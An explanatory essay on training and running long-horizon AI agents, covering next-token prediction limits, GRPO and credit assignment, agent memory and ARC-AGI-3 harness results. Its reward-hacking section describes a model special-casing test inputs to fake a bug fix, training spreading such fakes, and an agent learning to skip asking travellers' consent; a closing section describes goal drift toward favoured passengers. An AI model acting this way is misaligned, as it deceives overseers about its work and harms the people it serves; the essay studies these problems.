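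The harm this does depends on what else the model can observe. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible where observations reveal the hidden fact, so an agent that looks up the flight's status is unlikely to be misled much by its own guesses. For other cases they propose a remedy resembling DAgger, in which the model acts and an expert who knows the hidden fact shows what they would have done at that point. DAgger, however, prepares a learner for unfamiliar situations, and a learner that predicted the expert exactly would hardly need it, whereas the delusion about the boxes affects even an exact predictor, however many recordings it trains on. Recordings alone can't supply the correction either, because if the expert opened box 1 and the model opens box 2, the recording contains no information about what the model would have found.

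### The step that decides the route

In some tasks, next-token training doesn't even produce a good predictor. Bachmann and Nagarajan demonstrated this with a simple route-finding puzzle, the path-star graph. Several paths lead out from a central start without branching, and the goal is at the end of one of them. Each point, or node, has a number. The model reads a shuffled list of all the links between nodes, together with the start and the goal, and has to write out the route.

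For example, if the start is 7 and the goal is 16, the links might form the paths 7 → 12 → 31 → 4 and 7 → 25 → 8 → 16. The right answer is 7, 25, 8, 16. The easy way to find it is to work backwards from 16, since only 8 leads to 16, only 25 leads to 8, and only 7 leads to 25.

Under teacher forcing, the model has an even easier way to predict most of the answer. When it predicts 8, the correct 25 is already in its input, so it only has to find the link that starts at 25. It can predict 16 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. The cheat doesn't work for 25, because two links start at 7 and the model has to work out which one leads to 16.

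The trick also makes that choice harder to learn. The model could have learned one step of the backward search from each node on the route. Once it uses the trick to predict the later nodes, it has only the first node left to learn from, and it can predict that node reliably only if every step of its search is correct. If each of five steps has ten candidate operations, there are 100,000 combinations, and a combination with four correct steps predicts the first node no better than one with none.

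Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several networks, including GPT-2 and Mamba, which has a different design, on up to 200,000 of these puzzles until they fitted the training data perfectly. On new puzzles of the same shape, the models found the right route about as often as if they had picked a path at random. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the models almost always followed its path to the end, whether or not it led to the goal. On puzzles with five paths of four nodes each, a model like this gets the first node right 20% of the time and the other three every time, so its next-step accuracy is 80%. It gets the whole route right only 20% of the time, whereas a model with the same accuracy and independent errors would do so 41% of the time.

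Two changes to the training confirmed the cause. When the models had to write the route backwards, from the goal to the start, even those trained from scratch learned the task, because every node then follows directly from the one before. In the second change, the models had to produce the whole route at once, without seeing the correct earlier nodes during training. This was too hard in most cases, but on some of the easier graphs the models learned to solve new puzzles, including predicting the first node.

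These were small models from 2024 or earlier, and current ones can trace the route backwards in written reasoning before they answer. The puzzle matters more as a counterexample to the idea that next-token prediction is enough to learn any task. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also takes up this debate. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept earlier theoretical results showing that models can learn hard multi-step tasks from text that spells out the steps before the answer. But much human writing leaves those steps out. A clerk's transcript may show that she moved the Denver passengers first, but not the search through connecting flights that showed this was the right order.

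### Learning from scores

Reinforcement learning doesn't supply a correct history. If a model picks the wrong first node, it arrives at the wrong end and scores 0, however well it follows the links. When each attempt gets a single score r, the agent's objective takes a simple form. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, define it as a function of the model's parameters θ, which in words is:

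J(θ) = the average, over tasks x and over the model's own attempts y at each task, of the score r

The score comes from outside the model, often from a program whose inner workings the training algorithm knows nothing about. The algorithm can still work out how to raise it, using the policy gradient:

∇J = the average, over attempts, of (r − b) × Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

Here ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) is the direction in which to change the parameters to make action aₜ more likely after history hₜ. The formula adds up these directions over all the actions in an attempt, then multiplies the sum by the attempt's score r minus a baseline b, such as the average score. Attempts that score above the baseline become more likely, and those that score below it become less likely.

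The formula follows from three facts:

1. The average score is the sum, over all possible attempts, of each attempt's probability times its score. Only the probabilities depend on the parameters.
2. A small change in a probability equals the probability times the change in its logarithm. This turns the sum into an average, which the algorithm can estimate from a sample of attempts.
3. The probability of an attempt is the product of the probabilities of the model's actions and of the environment's responses. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The environment's terms then drop out, because the parameters don't affect how a database responds to a given call.

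Subtracting the baseline makes estimates from a small sample less noisy. It doesn't change their average, because the probabilities of all possible attempts must still add up to 1.

Pretraining follows almost the same formula. Its gradient is the average of Σ ∇ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over texts from the training data, each with a weight of 1. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts instead of those texts and weights each attempt by its score. Training on scores also corrects the mistake with the boxes. An agent that opens a box and reports a prize without looking inside is right half the time, while one that looks first can be right every time, so training makes looking more likely.

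Most of the models that Yue and colleagues studied had trained with a method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It has the model attempt the same task several times and uses the group itself as the baseline:

weight of an attempt = (its score − the group's mean score) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose four attempts at the Chicago rebooking score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the successful attempt gets a weight of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and each failure gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The algorithm makes every token in the successful attempt more likely and every token in the other three less likely, in proportion to these weights.

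| Scores of the four attempts | Weight of each success | Weight of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| All the same | 0 | 0 |

GRPO limits how much one lucky group can change the model, using a technique from an older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO). It divides each token's new probability by its probability when the model made the attempt, and stops moving the new probability further once the ratio leaves a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2. Developers can also add a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

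The last row of the table matters most for long tasks. If all four attempts fail, the model learns nothing from them. For the agent with a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 calls, all four attempts fail in 81% of groups, even though nearly every action in them is correct. Developers therefore need tasks that the model already completes some of the time, or a score that differs between failed attempts.

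### One score for thousands of actions

Giving every action in an attempt the same weight is crude. If an agent searches for the wrong date, notices, searches again and books the right flight, the update makes the wrong search more likely along with the right one. Working out which actions raised or lowered the score is called the credit assignment problem.

Averaging over many attempts can in principle show which actions help, because useful actions turn up more often in successes than in failures. But the number of attempts needed grows quickly as an action's effect shrinks. Suppose an agent succeeds about half the time, and one action raises its chance of success by 10 percentage points. Distinguishing that difference from chance, at two standard errors, takes about 200 attempts with the action and 200 without it. If the action adds only 1 percentage point, it takes about 20,000 of each.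 In a job with thousands of steps, most actions change the chance of success by 1 percentage point or less.

Pretraining gets far more feedback per token than training on results. A text of 200,000 tokens provides 200,000 separate prediction targets. An attempt of the same length, graded only as pass or fail, provides at most one bit of information, and an average of 0.29 bits if the agent succeeds 5% of the time.

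Some methods, such as PPO, get more out of each attempt by training a second network, called a value network, to estimate the final score from any point along the way. If the estimate is 0.6 before the agent gives away the last seat on tonight's flight and 0.1 afterwards, that action gets a weight of about −0.5, whatever happened in the rest of the attempt. But the value network learns from the same sparse scores, so its estimates are least reliable on long tasks, where they would be most useful.

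Developers can also award points for partial progress, such as one for each passenger who gets a new seat, so that the agent can learn even from tasks it doesn't finish. These points also change what the agent learns to do. An agent that earns a point per passenger has a reason to start with the easiest cases, and it may fill seats that stranded families needed.

### Why code and mathematics came first

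A verifiable reward is a training score that a program can compute. In the setting Yue and colleagues describe, the program returns 1 if the model's final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known solution, or if its code passes a set of tests, and 0 otherwise. A person has to write each problem and its solution or tests once, and the program can then score any number of attempts without human help. One of the open coding models in their study trained on just 12,000 programming problems.

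Few other kinds of work are as convenient for training on results. A failed proof or program does no harm, the developer can restart the task from the same point repeatedly, and the same answer always gets the same score. If an agent rebooked passengers after a storm, a program could check that everyone had a seat and that no flight was overbooked, but it couldn't easily check whether it was reasonable to split up a family of three. A person or another language model could judge that, but people are slow and expensive, and a model's judgement adds errors.

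The check has limits even in mathematics and code. A model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read a sample of the solutions by hand. A model will almost never pass a full set of tests by guessing, but the tests cover only the cases their author thought of.

The gains also seem to depend on how closely a task resembles the training. The research group Epoch AI found that AI capabilities began to improve faster around the time developers expanded reinforcement learning and models started to reason at length. An index based on WeirdML V2, a coding test, showed no such acceleration. In that test, a model has five chances to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. If that is right, the gains from training on results in one kind of programming did not fully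 carry over to another.

### New abilities or existing ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at using those it acquired in pretraining. Yue and colleagues tested this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. This is ordinary accuracy when k is 1, and as k grows large it measures how many of the problems a model can solve at all.

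Reinforcement learning can raise a model's accuracy on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. In an invented example with two problems, a model initially solves problem A in 10% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves A in 90% of its attempts and never solves B. Its average accuracy on a single attempt has risen from 6% to 45%. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve A and would have a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model could solve only A.

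Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several families of open models, on mathematics, code and questions about images. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt, but the base models, which hadn't had that training, overtook them as the number of attempts grew. With 128 attempts per problem, the base version of a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems on the Minerva mathematics test. Good guessing alone doesn't explain the base models' success, because the researchers found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 out of 25 of the hardest problems that the base model solved in another test. The base models already gave a reasonable probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote.

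The paper concludes that this training sharpened the models' existing abilities but narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's solutions, did extend that range. Training on prediction can therefore also add abilities, if the training text demonstrates them.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite for training that follows a curriculum, a planned order of problems that usually runs from easier to harder. The order could matter because, under the group-relative update, a model learns nothing from a problem it fails on every attempt. If it first practises on easier problems until it sometimes solves the hard one, the same update can then make it solve the hard one more reliably. Training on a fixed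 set of problems would miss this gain, so the results of Yue and colleagues apply to the training methods they tested and don't set a limit on reinforcement learning in general. They qualify their results in a similar way, and name longer training and repeated interaction with an environment as ways to go further.

The size of k is also a problem for their conclusion. As they point out, with an astronomical number of attempts even random tokens would spell out a correct solution, so whether a model already "has" an ability depends on how many attempts we allow. For short problems, 128 or 1,024 attempts is a sensible limit. But a model that gets each step right 90% of the time, without repairing its errors, completes a 50-step task about once in 190 attempts. For a 3,000-step task, its chance is about 1 in 10¹³⁷, so it would almost certainly fail at any realistic k, even though each step is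 within its abilities. If training raises its accuracy per step to 99.99%, it completes that task 74% of the time.

For agents, then, greater reliability can amount to a new ability. An agent often can't make 128 attempts and keep the best result, because some actions, such as giving away the last seat, can't be repeated. The loss of range that Yue and colleagues found is still a drawback, because an agent that has stopped trying unusual approaches may have nothing left to try when its usual one fails.

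### What falling loss says about long tasks

Pachocki makes the strongest recent case for prediction. He argues that the methods AI developers use mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), his post reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's held-out code, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70.

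These differences are larger than they look. A loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct token an average probability (geometric mean) of 37%, while a loss of 0.76 means 47%. Over 1,000 tokens of code, the lower loss makes the exact text about 10¹⁰⁰ times more probable. No agent has to reproduce an exact text, but a model can only improve this much by learning many regularities, including some that connect distant parts of a program.

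OpenAI's loss also fell fastest in the year when those mathematical results appeared. Cotra and Denain date the steep fall from February 2026, but it may not last. In *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) notes that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Part of the steep fall would then come from a backlog of research. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

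A lower loss can help with long tasks, since even a small gain in next-step accuracy can greatly extend the step horizon. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks of two to four hours on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), a Chinese news report. But new models usually also come with new reinforcement learning, so these figures don't show how much of the gain came from better prediction.

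Comparing models with similar losses gives a better idea of what loss doesn't measure. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, o3 scored 147, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 159 less than a year later. If Lorica's scores are on a similar scale, the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 was larger than the 12-point gain from o3 to GPT-5.4 Pro.

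Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated the effect across 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a linear regression that predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from its release date and its base model's loss. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the rate at which the best open models improved (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result barely changed when he measured loss on web pages or other text instead of code. About half of the progress among open models therefore doesn't show up in pretraining loss, though he is unsure whether this holds for the leading closed models.

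Some of what loss misses matters especially for long tasks. Pachocki notes, according to overfeed.news, that letting a model reason step by step does not lower its loss. Yet reasoning let models complete much longer running sums. Loss is also an average over all tokens, so a model can have a low loss and still guess at the one node that decides the route. And because the histories are always correct, loss doesn't measure whether a model recovers from its own mistakes or treats its own guesses as evidence. For example, a model with the lowest possible loss on the recordings of the two boxes would still announce a prize in whichever box it opened.

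### When the score and the goal differ

Reinforcement learning optimizes only the score. If a model raises its score without doing what its developers wanted, the update makes that behaviour more likely too. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Suppose a model has to fix a bug and scores 1 if the program passes its tests. In one of four attempts, it adds code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. In the other three, it tries to fix the bug itself and comes close but fails. The fake fix gets a weight of 1.73 and the other attempts get −0.58 each, the same weights as if the first had been a real solution.

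A behaviour like this can spread quickly. One simple form of training keeps the attempts that pass and teaches the model to imitate them. Suppose that at first only 1% of attempts fake a solution, but fakes pass 90% of the time and honest attempts pass 10% of the time. If the model reproduces the mix of passing attempts exactly, the share of fakes rises to 8% after one round, 45% after two and 88% after three. If honest attempts passed 80% of the time, the share after three rounds would be only 1.4%. Training therefore favours cheating most on tasks that the model can rarely complete honestly, as is often the case with long tasks.

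Cheating can also be less blatant. The airline test gives no credit for asking the traveller before rebooking her, and the extra step could go wrong, so training on that score would push the agent slightly towards not asking. A model that imitates human clerks would normally ask, because clerks do. Models pick up many such habits through imitation that nobody thought to check, and training on results protects them only if they help the score. A penalty for moving away from the original model preserves some of these habits but slows learning.

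Developers can improve the check by keeping some tests hidden from the model, forbidding changes to a booking without the traveller's consent, or having people read a sample of attempts. Each measure closes a particular loophole, but someone has to think of that loophole first, and a task with thousands of steps has room for more loopholes than a task with four. Kaplan had such difficulties in mind when he responded to OpenAI's proposal that AI companies agree on limits to pretraining loss. In Lorica's summary, he objected that such a limit would give companies an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, despite the alignment problems it brings.

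## Memory that outlasts the context window

Training determines how an agent responds to the text it reads, but a language model's parameters stay fixed while it works, and it keeps nothing else from one call to the next. All its information about the current job has to fit in the context window, and a day's work can produce more text than the window holds.

Suppose each of the storm agent's 3,000 calls adds 1,000 tokens to the record, counting the model's reasoning, the tool call and the result. By the end of the day, the record has 3 million tokens. Current models have context windows of a million tokens or more (Fox, Wang and colleagues, *PRO-LONG*, 2026), so the agent runs out of room before the afternoon is over. The one multi-day run with a published count produced tokens at a similar rate. According to Huxiu's *AI竞争胜负手转向Harness* (2026), a system called Prime Agent played the factory-building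 game Factorio for seven days and produced over 23 million tokens, or about 3.3 million a day. It spread the work over 633 subagents, which are separate runs of a model that each handle part of a job.

Cost is a problem even before the window is full, because the model processes the whole history again at every call. With an unlimited window, the model would process 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 3,000) tokens over the 3,000 calls, or about 4.5 billion. Providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed (a tenth of the usual price, for the models Fox and colleagues used), but the total cost still grows with the square of the number of calls.

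### The forms of memory

Fox and colleagues distinguish the information an agent accesses, which is in its context window, from the information accessible to it, which it can reach only through tools. Forms of memory differ in what they save and how they retrieve it.

The simplest form of memory is the raw history. The harness adds every message, tool call and result to the prompt, and the model processes all of it each time. Once the window is full, some harnesses use rolling truncation, which deletes the oldest messages to make room for new ones. The storm agent would then lose the morning's promises first, however important they were.

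Notes are text that the model writes for later use and the harness copies into the next prompt. They let the model discard a thousand search results and keep one line per passenger. But the model has to choose what to keep before it is clear what later steps will need, and if it writes down a wrong guess, it will later treat that guess as a fact.

An agent with a file system can keep notes in files, as coding agents often do to track their progress. A file takes up no room in the context window until the agent opens it, but the agent has to know that the file exists, open it at the right moment and keep it up to date. This can take up much of its effort. Fox and colleagues gave a coding agent running GPT-5.5 a set of puzzle games and no memory beyond its context window and the files it wrote. The agent spent 59% of its tool calls managing those files, but when the researchers wiped the files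 after every call, its score fell only from 24.0% to 19.9%.

The agent can also search a complete record. In PRO-LONG, the harness developed by Fox and colleagues, the software automatically logs every observation, action and outcome, along with the agent's brief statement of its plan. The agent searches the log with text queries or short programs. In some games, the log grew beyond 320,000 lines. With the log, the same agent scored 41.2%. It can still miss relevant entries if it doesn't know to look for them or searches for the wrong words.

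Compaction replaces a long history with a shorter version, usually a summary written by the model, and work continues from there. The summary is always in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to decide to look anything up. Anything the summary leaves out is lost unless the harness has kept the original history.

Retained reasoning is the private text a model writes before it answers, kept for later calls. Some harnesses delete this text after each turn and keep only the reply. If the provider's software retains it, it is included automatically in the next call, often in a form the harness's operator can't read. Retaining it preserves reasons, such as why the agent was holding two seats on the 17:10 flight, but it also fills the context window faster and preserves mistaken theories along with correct ones. In the injected-error experiment, the models that withstood their own earlier mistakes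 were running on software that had deleted their earlier reasoning, so retaining everything may have a drawback.

Finally, developers can store information in the model's weights (its parameters) by training it further on data they choose. What the model learns then affects every call without taking up any of the context window. But training is slow, new material can damage older abilities, and no one can open the weights and correct a single fact. Retraining is therefore impractical for information that changes during a task, such as an airline passenger's travel plans.

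### A detail that a summary drops

In this invented example, the harness compacts the storm agent's history whenever it reaches 250,000 tokens.

1. At call 120, a passenger named Okafor writes that he can't connect through Toronto, because he has no Canadian visa. The agent books him on a direct flight to Boston at 19:30.
2. At call 250, the window reaches the limit and the model writes a summary of 5,000 tokens. One line reads "Okafor: confirmed, direct to Boston, 19:30". The visa no longer seems to matter, so the model leaves it out.
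3. The harness deletes the history and continues from the summary.
4. At call 900, the airline cancels the 19:30 flight. The agent looks for the earliest arrival in Boston and finds one through Toronto.
5. The booking tool checks for free seats but not for visas, so it confirms the change. At the airport, staff refuse to let Mr Okafor board.

Checking each step separately would reveal little wrong. The summary was accurate, and the new flight was the best choice given what the agent could still read. Fox and colleagues describe the general problem that a summary can discard details whose relevance becomes clear only later.

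Repeated compaction makes such losses more likely. A day's work of 3 million tokens would need about 12 summaries, each written partly from the one before. If each summary has a 95% chance of keeping a given detail, a detail from the first hour has a 54% chance of surviving all 12. A searchable log would still contain the visa message, but the agent would have to search for Mr Okafor's name before rebooking him.

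### Information that is present but unused

The same mistake could have happened with the visa message still in the prompt. Language models tend to get worse at using information as their input grows, a problem researchers call context rot. An agent that has lost a fact needs to keep more text, but one that overlooks a fact in its prompt may need to read less.

To tell the failures apart, a researcher can vary how much the model reads while keeping the full record available. Fox and colleagues lowered the limit at which Codex compacts GPT-5.5's history from 244,000 tokens to 64,000. With the searchable log, the score rose from 41.2% to 44.3%, which is within the range of chance. Without the log, the score fell at every reduction. They found the same pattern when they cut the limit for Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, from a million tokens to 100,000. Its score stayed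 within 0.3 points with the log and dropped by more than five points without it.

So the larger windows helped only when they held information the agent couldn't get any other way. The agent with a log gained nothing from the extra room, though it might have if reading a long history had no drawback. This is fairly weak evidence that performance declines as the history grows, since the researchers ran most of these settings only once and measured scores for whole games. OpenAI describes the harm from a fuller window as slight for its own models, which fits the small effect of length on the largest models in the running-sum experiment.

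An agent may also have a complete record but be unable to use it well. When GPT-5.5 could only open and read the log, it scored 23.1%, no better than the agent with a full set of tools but no log. Text search raised this to 27.2%, and running Python programs raised it to 38.3%. Some of the last gain probably came from using Python to plan moves rather than from better retrieval.

### Puzzle games without instructions

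The games in these experiments come from ARC-AGI-3, which has produced the clearest evidence so far of how much memory matters. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds AI benchmarks, describes a set of small video games with no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nothing explains what the keys do or how to win. In one game, the player steers through a maze and disarms turrets. In another, rewinding time creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path, and the player has to use these ghosts to hold switches open.

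Each game has several levels, and later levels combine rules the player discovered in earlier ones. The foundation had ten members of the public try every game and kept only games that at least two of them completed. There are 25 public games and 110 hidden ones, and ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 of the hidden games, the semi-private set.

A level's score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a typical successful human:

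score for a level = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 115%

An AI that takes 20 actions where the human took 10 scores 25%. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels count as zero. An agent that forgets what it has learned scores badly even if it eventually wins, because relearning it takes extra actions. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

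### Two settings and a threefold gain

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games in ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) traces much of the problem to memory. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also discarded the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Each board takes 4,096 characters, one per cell, so this limit leaves room for only about 42 boards.

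OpenAI retained the reasoning and replaced truncation with compaction, as it does in ChatGPT and Codex. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it generated a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. Its researchers saw the model think for less time before each action and follow more coherent strategies. They did not publish a score for either change alone, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

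In September, ARC Prize ran a similar comparison itself with a newer model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses on the semi-private games. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness retains the model's private reasoning between calls and compacts long conversations. The table gives the results by reasoning effort, with costs rounded to the nearest $100.

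| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

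Astra kept careful notes in the Standard harness, inventing a shorthand for each game with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for its own position, load and direction. But the notes were a poor substitute for the fuller history. The adapter added 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. Longer reasoning seems to have made up for some of the missing memory, presumably by letting the model reconstruct more of the game from the current board and its notes.

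The adapter was also cheaper at every level of effort. Some of the savings may be because the Standard runs got stuck more often, but they also appear in games both harnesses solved. Across these 167 pairs of runs, which include public games, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time.

### What the comparison isolates

Both sets of results in the table come from the same model playing the same games under the same scoring rule, so better training or a larger network can't explain the difference. Astra could already work out the rules and plan a solution, but the Standard harness often prevented it from building on what it had worked out.

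The comparison doesn't identify which kind of memory was responsible, because the adapter changes several things at once. In the bottom row, with effort set to "none", the score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. If that setting means the model wrote no private reasoning, the adapter had little of it to retain, and most of the gain would have come from keeping and compacting the rest of the conversation. But ARC Prize reports only single runs, and the Standard harness scored lower at low effort than at none, which suggests that chance or some quirk of the setup can change a score considerably.

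The Standard harness removes information and also puts the model in a situation unlike its training. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning in the conversation, and the harness deletes that reasoning. The 36-point loss therefore reflects the effect of removing a form of memory that this model had learned to rely on. The effect on other models may differ, and a model that had learned to work from its own notes might lose much less.

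Experiments by Fox and colleagues make it less likely that the whole effect is specific to OpenAI's software. Their searchable log is plain text that any model can use, and it raised the scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 by 16 to 21 points on the public games. The baseline agents already had coding tools and a context window of about 250,000 tokens.

### Whether a maker's harness spoils the comparison

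Critics object that a score obtained with the maker's own software is a poor basis for comparing models. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, notes that many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the first came from the adapter and the second from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness. That is still eight times Sol's score, so the newer model is much better by either measure, contrary to what Constantin's headline suggests. Sol's 38.3% isn't comparable with Astra's 99.9% either, because it comes from the public games. ARC Prize described those as easier than the hidden ones in its April report, but describes them as harder in its current testing policy.

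ARC Prize had good evidence for its decision in April to rule out special harnesses for its official leaderboard. On a variant of one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built with a few of the public games in mind. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The researchers had in effect solved part of the test for the model, and their solution didn't carry over to the other game.

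Retained reasoning and compaction contain no such help, since neither setting is specific to puzzles. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, made the same distinction in his response to OpenAI. He rejects harnesses that include knowledge of the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use. He concedes that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", which he finds acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

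Part of the disagreement is over what counts as the test and what counts as the agent. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) treats the information an agent receives and the actions open to it as part of the test, and holds them fixed when comparing agents. On that view, ARC Prize's two harnesses could be the same test, because the games and moves are identical, or different tests, because the text that reaches the model at each call differs. The Standard harness measures how well models do with a minimal memory. Someone choosing an agent for a long job would learn more from the adapter, since customers can turn its settings on. Although the Standard harness is the same for every model, it isn't neutral, because it most penalises models that rely on what it deletes.

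ARC Prize now reports both results with labels, which answers most of the objection, but the labels are easily omitted. ARC Prize's *Results* page for November lists 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 without naming a harness. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% only with a provider adapter. With several models this close to the maximum, the benchmark can no longer rank the best ones when they have such help.

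### Learning from one task to the next

In all of these tests, the agent carries nothing over from one game to the next. A human clerk who works through one storm is better prepared for the next. An agent could improve in the same way by keeping its records between tasks or by changing its weights.

Fox and colleagues tested the first approach on NetHack, a dungeon game in which a single attempt can take over 10,000 actions and death is permanent. An agent played five games in a row and kept its log throughout. The score for each game estimates the chance that a human who got equally far would go on to win. In the first game, the log made a modest difference. Over five games, the best score averaged 24.5% for GPT-5.6 with the log and 13.5% without it. For Kimi K3, the averages were 11.3% and 5.1%. Agents with and without the log had the same number of attempts, so the gap isn't explained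 by luck alone, even though a best score tends to rise with more attempts when an agent learns nothing.

It is less certain what the agents learned, because all five games in a series used the same random seed, the number from which NetHack generates its dungeon. An agent could therefore benefit from remembering where the stairs were or what killed it last time, without becoming a better player in general. A fairer test of general skill would let an agent keep its log from one set of dungeons and measure how well it plays in new ones.

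Other systems try to extract general lessons. Among those that Fox and colleagues survey, ReasoningBank turns past experience into short entries for later use, and SkillRL turns records of past attempts into reusable skills. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent that stores memories, writes its own skills and rewrites its own prompt while it plays Pokémon Red and Emerald. It started with no stored memories or purpose-built tools and got through early and middle stages of the games. Of these systems, only SkillRL, which also uses reinforcement learning, requires changes to the model's weights.

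The main recent experiments with changing a model's weights during a test come from ARC Prize's contests on its earlier, non-interactive puzzles. In test-time training, a program briefly trains the model on a puzzle's few worked examples, often along with altered copies of them, before the model answers. The April report calls this the breakthrough of the 2024 contest, where it reached 53.5% on the first version of the puzzles. The winning team in 2025 combined it with artificially generated training puzzles and scored 24% on the harder second version, using a model of only 4 billion parameters. The best score on that version in 2026 was 91.25%, and Faisal credits the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and adaptation during the test. These methods show that a small model can learn usefully from very few examples, but they mostly adapt it to the current puzzle, and the model loses what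 it learned if the program resets the weights before the next one.

Notes can already replace weight changes for storing facts about a particular place or customer, and they are usually better. An agent can use a note as soon as it is written, and a person can read, correct or delete it. A note about Mr Okafor's visa would also still work after the airline switched to a different model.

Notes are a weaker substitute for skill. An agent with 1,000 lessons of 200 tokens each would have to read 200,000 tokens at every call to use them all, so it has to pick out the few that apply. That requires recognising what kind of situation it is in, which it may be bad at. A model that misreads seat maps will probably keep misreading them even with a note in its prompt to look carefully, whereas training on many seat maps could improve its perception. There is not yet a published comparison in which one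 agent learns from a long series of jobs through notes, another learns through training on the same jobs, and both then face new ones.

Developers can use both, because the records an agent keeps can become training data for its successor. The April report gives step-by-step reasoning as a precedent. Researchers first added it through the prompt, and OpenAI later trained it into o1.

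## Holding to one goal over thousands of steps

An agent can have a complete record of a job and still stop working towards its goal. Suppose the storm agent is told to get all the passengers home as early as possible. By mid-afternoon, a few frequent flyers have written to it dozens of times, and it has begun to save the best seats for them, even though the instruction is still in its prompt, unchanged. This gradual departure from an assigned goal is called goal drift.

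### What counts as goal drift

Goal drift differs from forgetting, which is a loss of information. If the agent sends Mr Okafor through Toronto because a summary left out his visa problem, restoring his message fixes the mistake. But if the agent drifts while the instruction is still in its prompt, there is nothing to restore.

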